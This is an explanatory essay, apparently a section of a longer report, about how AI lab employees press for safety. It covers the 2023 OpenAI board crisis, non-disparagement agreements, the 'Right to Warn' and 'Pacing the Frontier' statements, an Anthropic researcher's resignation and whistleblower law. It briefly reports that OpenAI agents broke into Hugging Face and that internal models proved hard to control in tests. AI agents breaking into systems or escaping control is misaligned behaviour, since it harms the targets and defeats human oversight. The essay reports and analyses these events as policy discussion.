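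Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Many of them admired Altman and distrusted a board that would not explain itself, so the sale does not show that they signed for the money. But their loyalty and their financial interests both favoured bringing him back. By contrast, staff who threatened to leave unless the company delayed a profitable model would be putting the value of their own shares at risk.

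It is unclear whether the dismissal would have made OpenAI safer. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review for the new board found a breakdown in trust, and concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the decision last. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on releases, could face the same problem if it blocked a model that most of the staff wanted to launch.

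### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Developers can also use employees' shares to keep them quiet after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, told the New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose them.

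Altman apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. But Vox then published company documents that contained such powers and had his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises. In July the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also banned criticism. He said Anthropic was removing the bans and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

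This is the clearest case of a protest changing company practice, and the change made later protests easier. OpenAI also lost little by making it. The company gave up a power that it said it had never used, and keeping that power would have put off recruits.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The group asked AI companies to:

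- stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support open criticism by current and former staff;
- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangers from AI broke no law. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. The last request was the hardest for companies to accept, since they can't know what an employee will decide to publish. Employees can still lose their jobs for sharing sensitive information, as three OpenAI safety researchers did in October 2026.

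### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026 many more employees were willing to sign a public statement about the danger. The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that time.

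*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatures. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

The table compares the statement with the 2023 letter. The 2026 figures come from a count by Andrew Trask, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, and they include people in sales and other non-research jobs, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

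| Statement | Employer | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to leave, November 2023 | OpenAI | More than 700 | Over 90% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The bigger difference is that nobody threatened to leave in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said, according to Axios, that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signers were therefore asking the government to act on a position their employers also held. A company can favour tools for a possible future slowdown without giving up anything today.

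Mowshowitz argues that so many senior people signed because the cautious wording didn't require them to agree on how large the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the signers were "softpedaling" and objected that talk of security measures made the problem sound manageable by normal means. Both may be right. The wording let staff discover how many colleagues at rival labs were worried, but it didn't commit any of them to act.

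The statement had no visible effect on training. OpenAI had already paused some of its work because of the break-in, and on 28 August, a month after the statement, it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. In September, a group of lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

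### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, six weeks after signing "Pacing the Frontier", and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they kept racing because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

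Coxon worried that the pressure to race would eventually make Anthropic cut corners. He did not accuse it of specific misconduct, and in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He had been there for only four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. Giving up those shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

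Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had signed the same statement in July, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that the 10% figure was a personal estimate, and that some serious researchers put the risk far lower. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

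Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) credits the greater attention this time to Coxon's colleagues, who confirmed his account while still working at the company. That probably helped, but the resignation also followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies, so the public had more reason to listen.

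Politicians responded within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and a day later he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

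Coxon and Amodei disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei did offer to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, as Reece (2026) records in *Pacing the frontier*.

Those offers are hard to credit to Coxon. Anthropic had discussed a conditional slowdown in June, Pachocki had called for slower development two days before the resignation, and Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind "over the last few months". Public attention may have affected the timing or strength of the companies' promises. Paddo argues that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That undervalues the evaluators if they do get employee-like access, but the race continued, and Anthropic released a record-setting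 model two months later.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

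### Staff doubts about unreleased models

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the companies (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). These people said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

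An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more time for security. These are real changes if the companies carry them out, but neither response shows that staff pressure caused them, and the summer's break-ins gave the companies enough reason to make them anyway.

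Mills' sources are anonymous and include people outside the companies, so the report can't show what share of the staff has these doubts. It shows that the disagreement is no longer only about release dates. One option under discussion is to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would protect the public from misuse but not from a model that escapes. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Keeping models internal would also leave employees among the few people able to warn others about them.

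### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

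Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person monthly updates and inform their directors at least every quarter.

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter that many AI dangers were not illegal. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety policies, so an employee who sees their company ignoring its policy can now report a legal violation. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or a manager, not only those who work on risk.

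| What an employee does | Main protection |
|---|---|
| A safety tester reports a specific catastrophic danger to the attorney general | SB 53 |
| A pre-training researcher reports the same danger, but no broken law | Probably none, unless their job includes managing such risks |
| Any employee tells a state agency that a large lab ignored its safety policy | California's general whistleblower law |
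| Any employee tells the securities regulator that a prospectus misleads investors | Federal securities law |
| Any employee publishes confidential test results | Usually none |

SB 53 would not have protected Coxon's posts, because he worked on pre-training and addressed the public. A safety researcher who takes a concern to METR is not clearly protected either, because METR is a private organisation rather than a government authority. This gap matters more as labs rely more on outside evaluators.

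Whistleblowers' protection also depends on where they work. The European Union's AI Act extends its whistleblower rules to reports that a company has broken the act. In May 2025 the American senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law to protect AI workers who report dangers even when no law has been broken. None of these measures lets employees stop a release, and they offer little to someone whose only concern is that the industry is moving too fast.

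### Staying or leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people in an organisation that is getting worse can either leave or stay and complain. A believable threat to leave makes managers listen, but someone who has left can no longer make it. The people most likely to complain may also be the first to leave, because they care most.

Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows how staying can help. His estimate carried weight because he still led the work it concerned, and he can object to a risky training run before it happens. Coxon could no longer do that, but he could speak without an employer's approval, and he had stopped helping to build models he considered dangerous. The case for leaving is also stronger for a pre-training researcher like Coxon, who would make the next model more capable by staying, than for an alignment researcher like Hubinger,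 whose departure may make it less safe. It is stronger still if the researcher doesn't join another frontier lab.

Employees have won at least one specific demand even though most of them stayed. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The contract was small for Google, and the company dropped the pledge in February 2025.

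The protesters at Google and the OpenAI staff of 2023 each asked their employer for one thing it could clearly grant or refuse. Recent safety protests have mostly warned of danger or asked governments to act. Safety-minded staff could copy the earlier approach by agreeing to stop work on a model if it fails a specific test and the company continues anyway. They would need to agree on the test before the result was known, because an ambiguous result would divide them when they needed to act together.

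Employees' leverage from leaving or threatening to leave may not last long, because a lab that can continue its research with AI agents would lose less if 50 people walked out. The few employees who still decided what to build would have more power than before, but in most labs they also hold the most shares.
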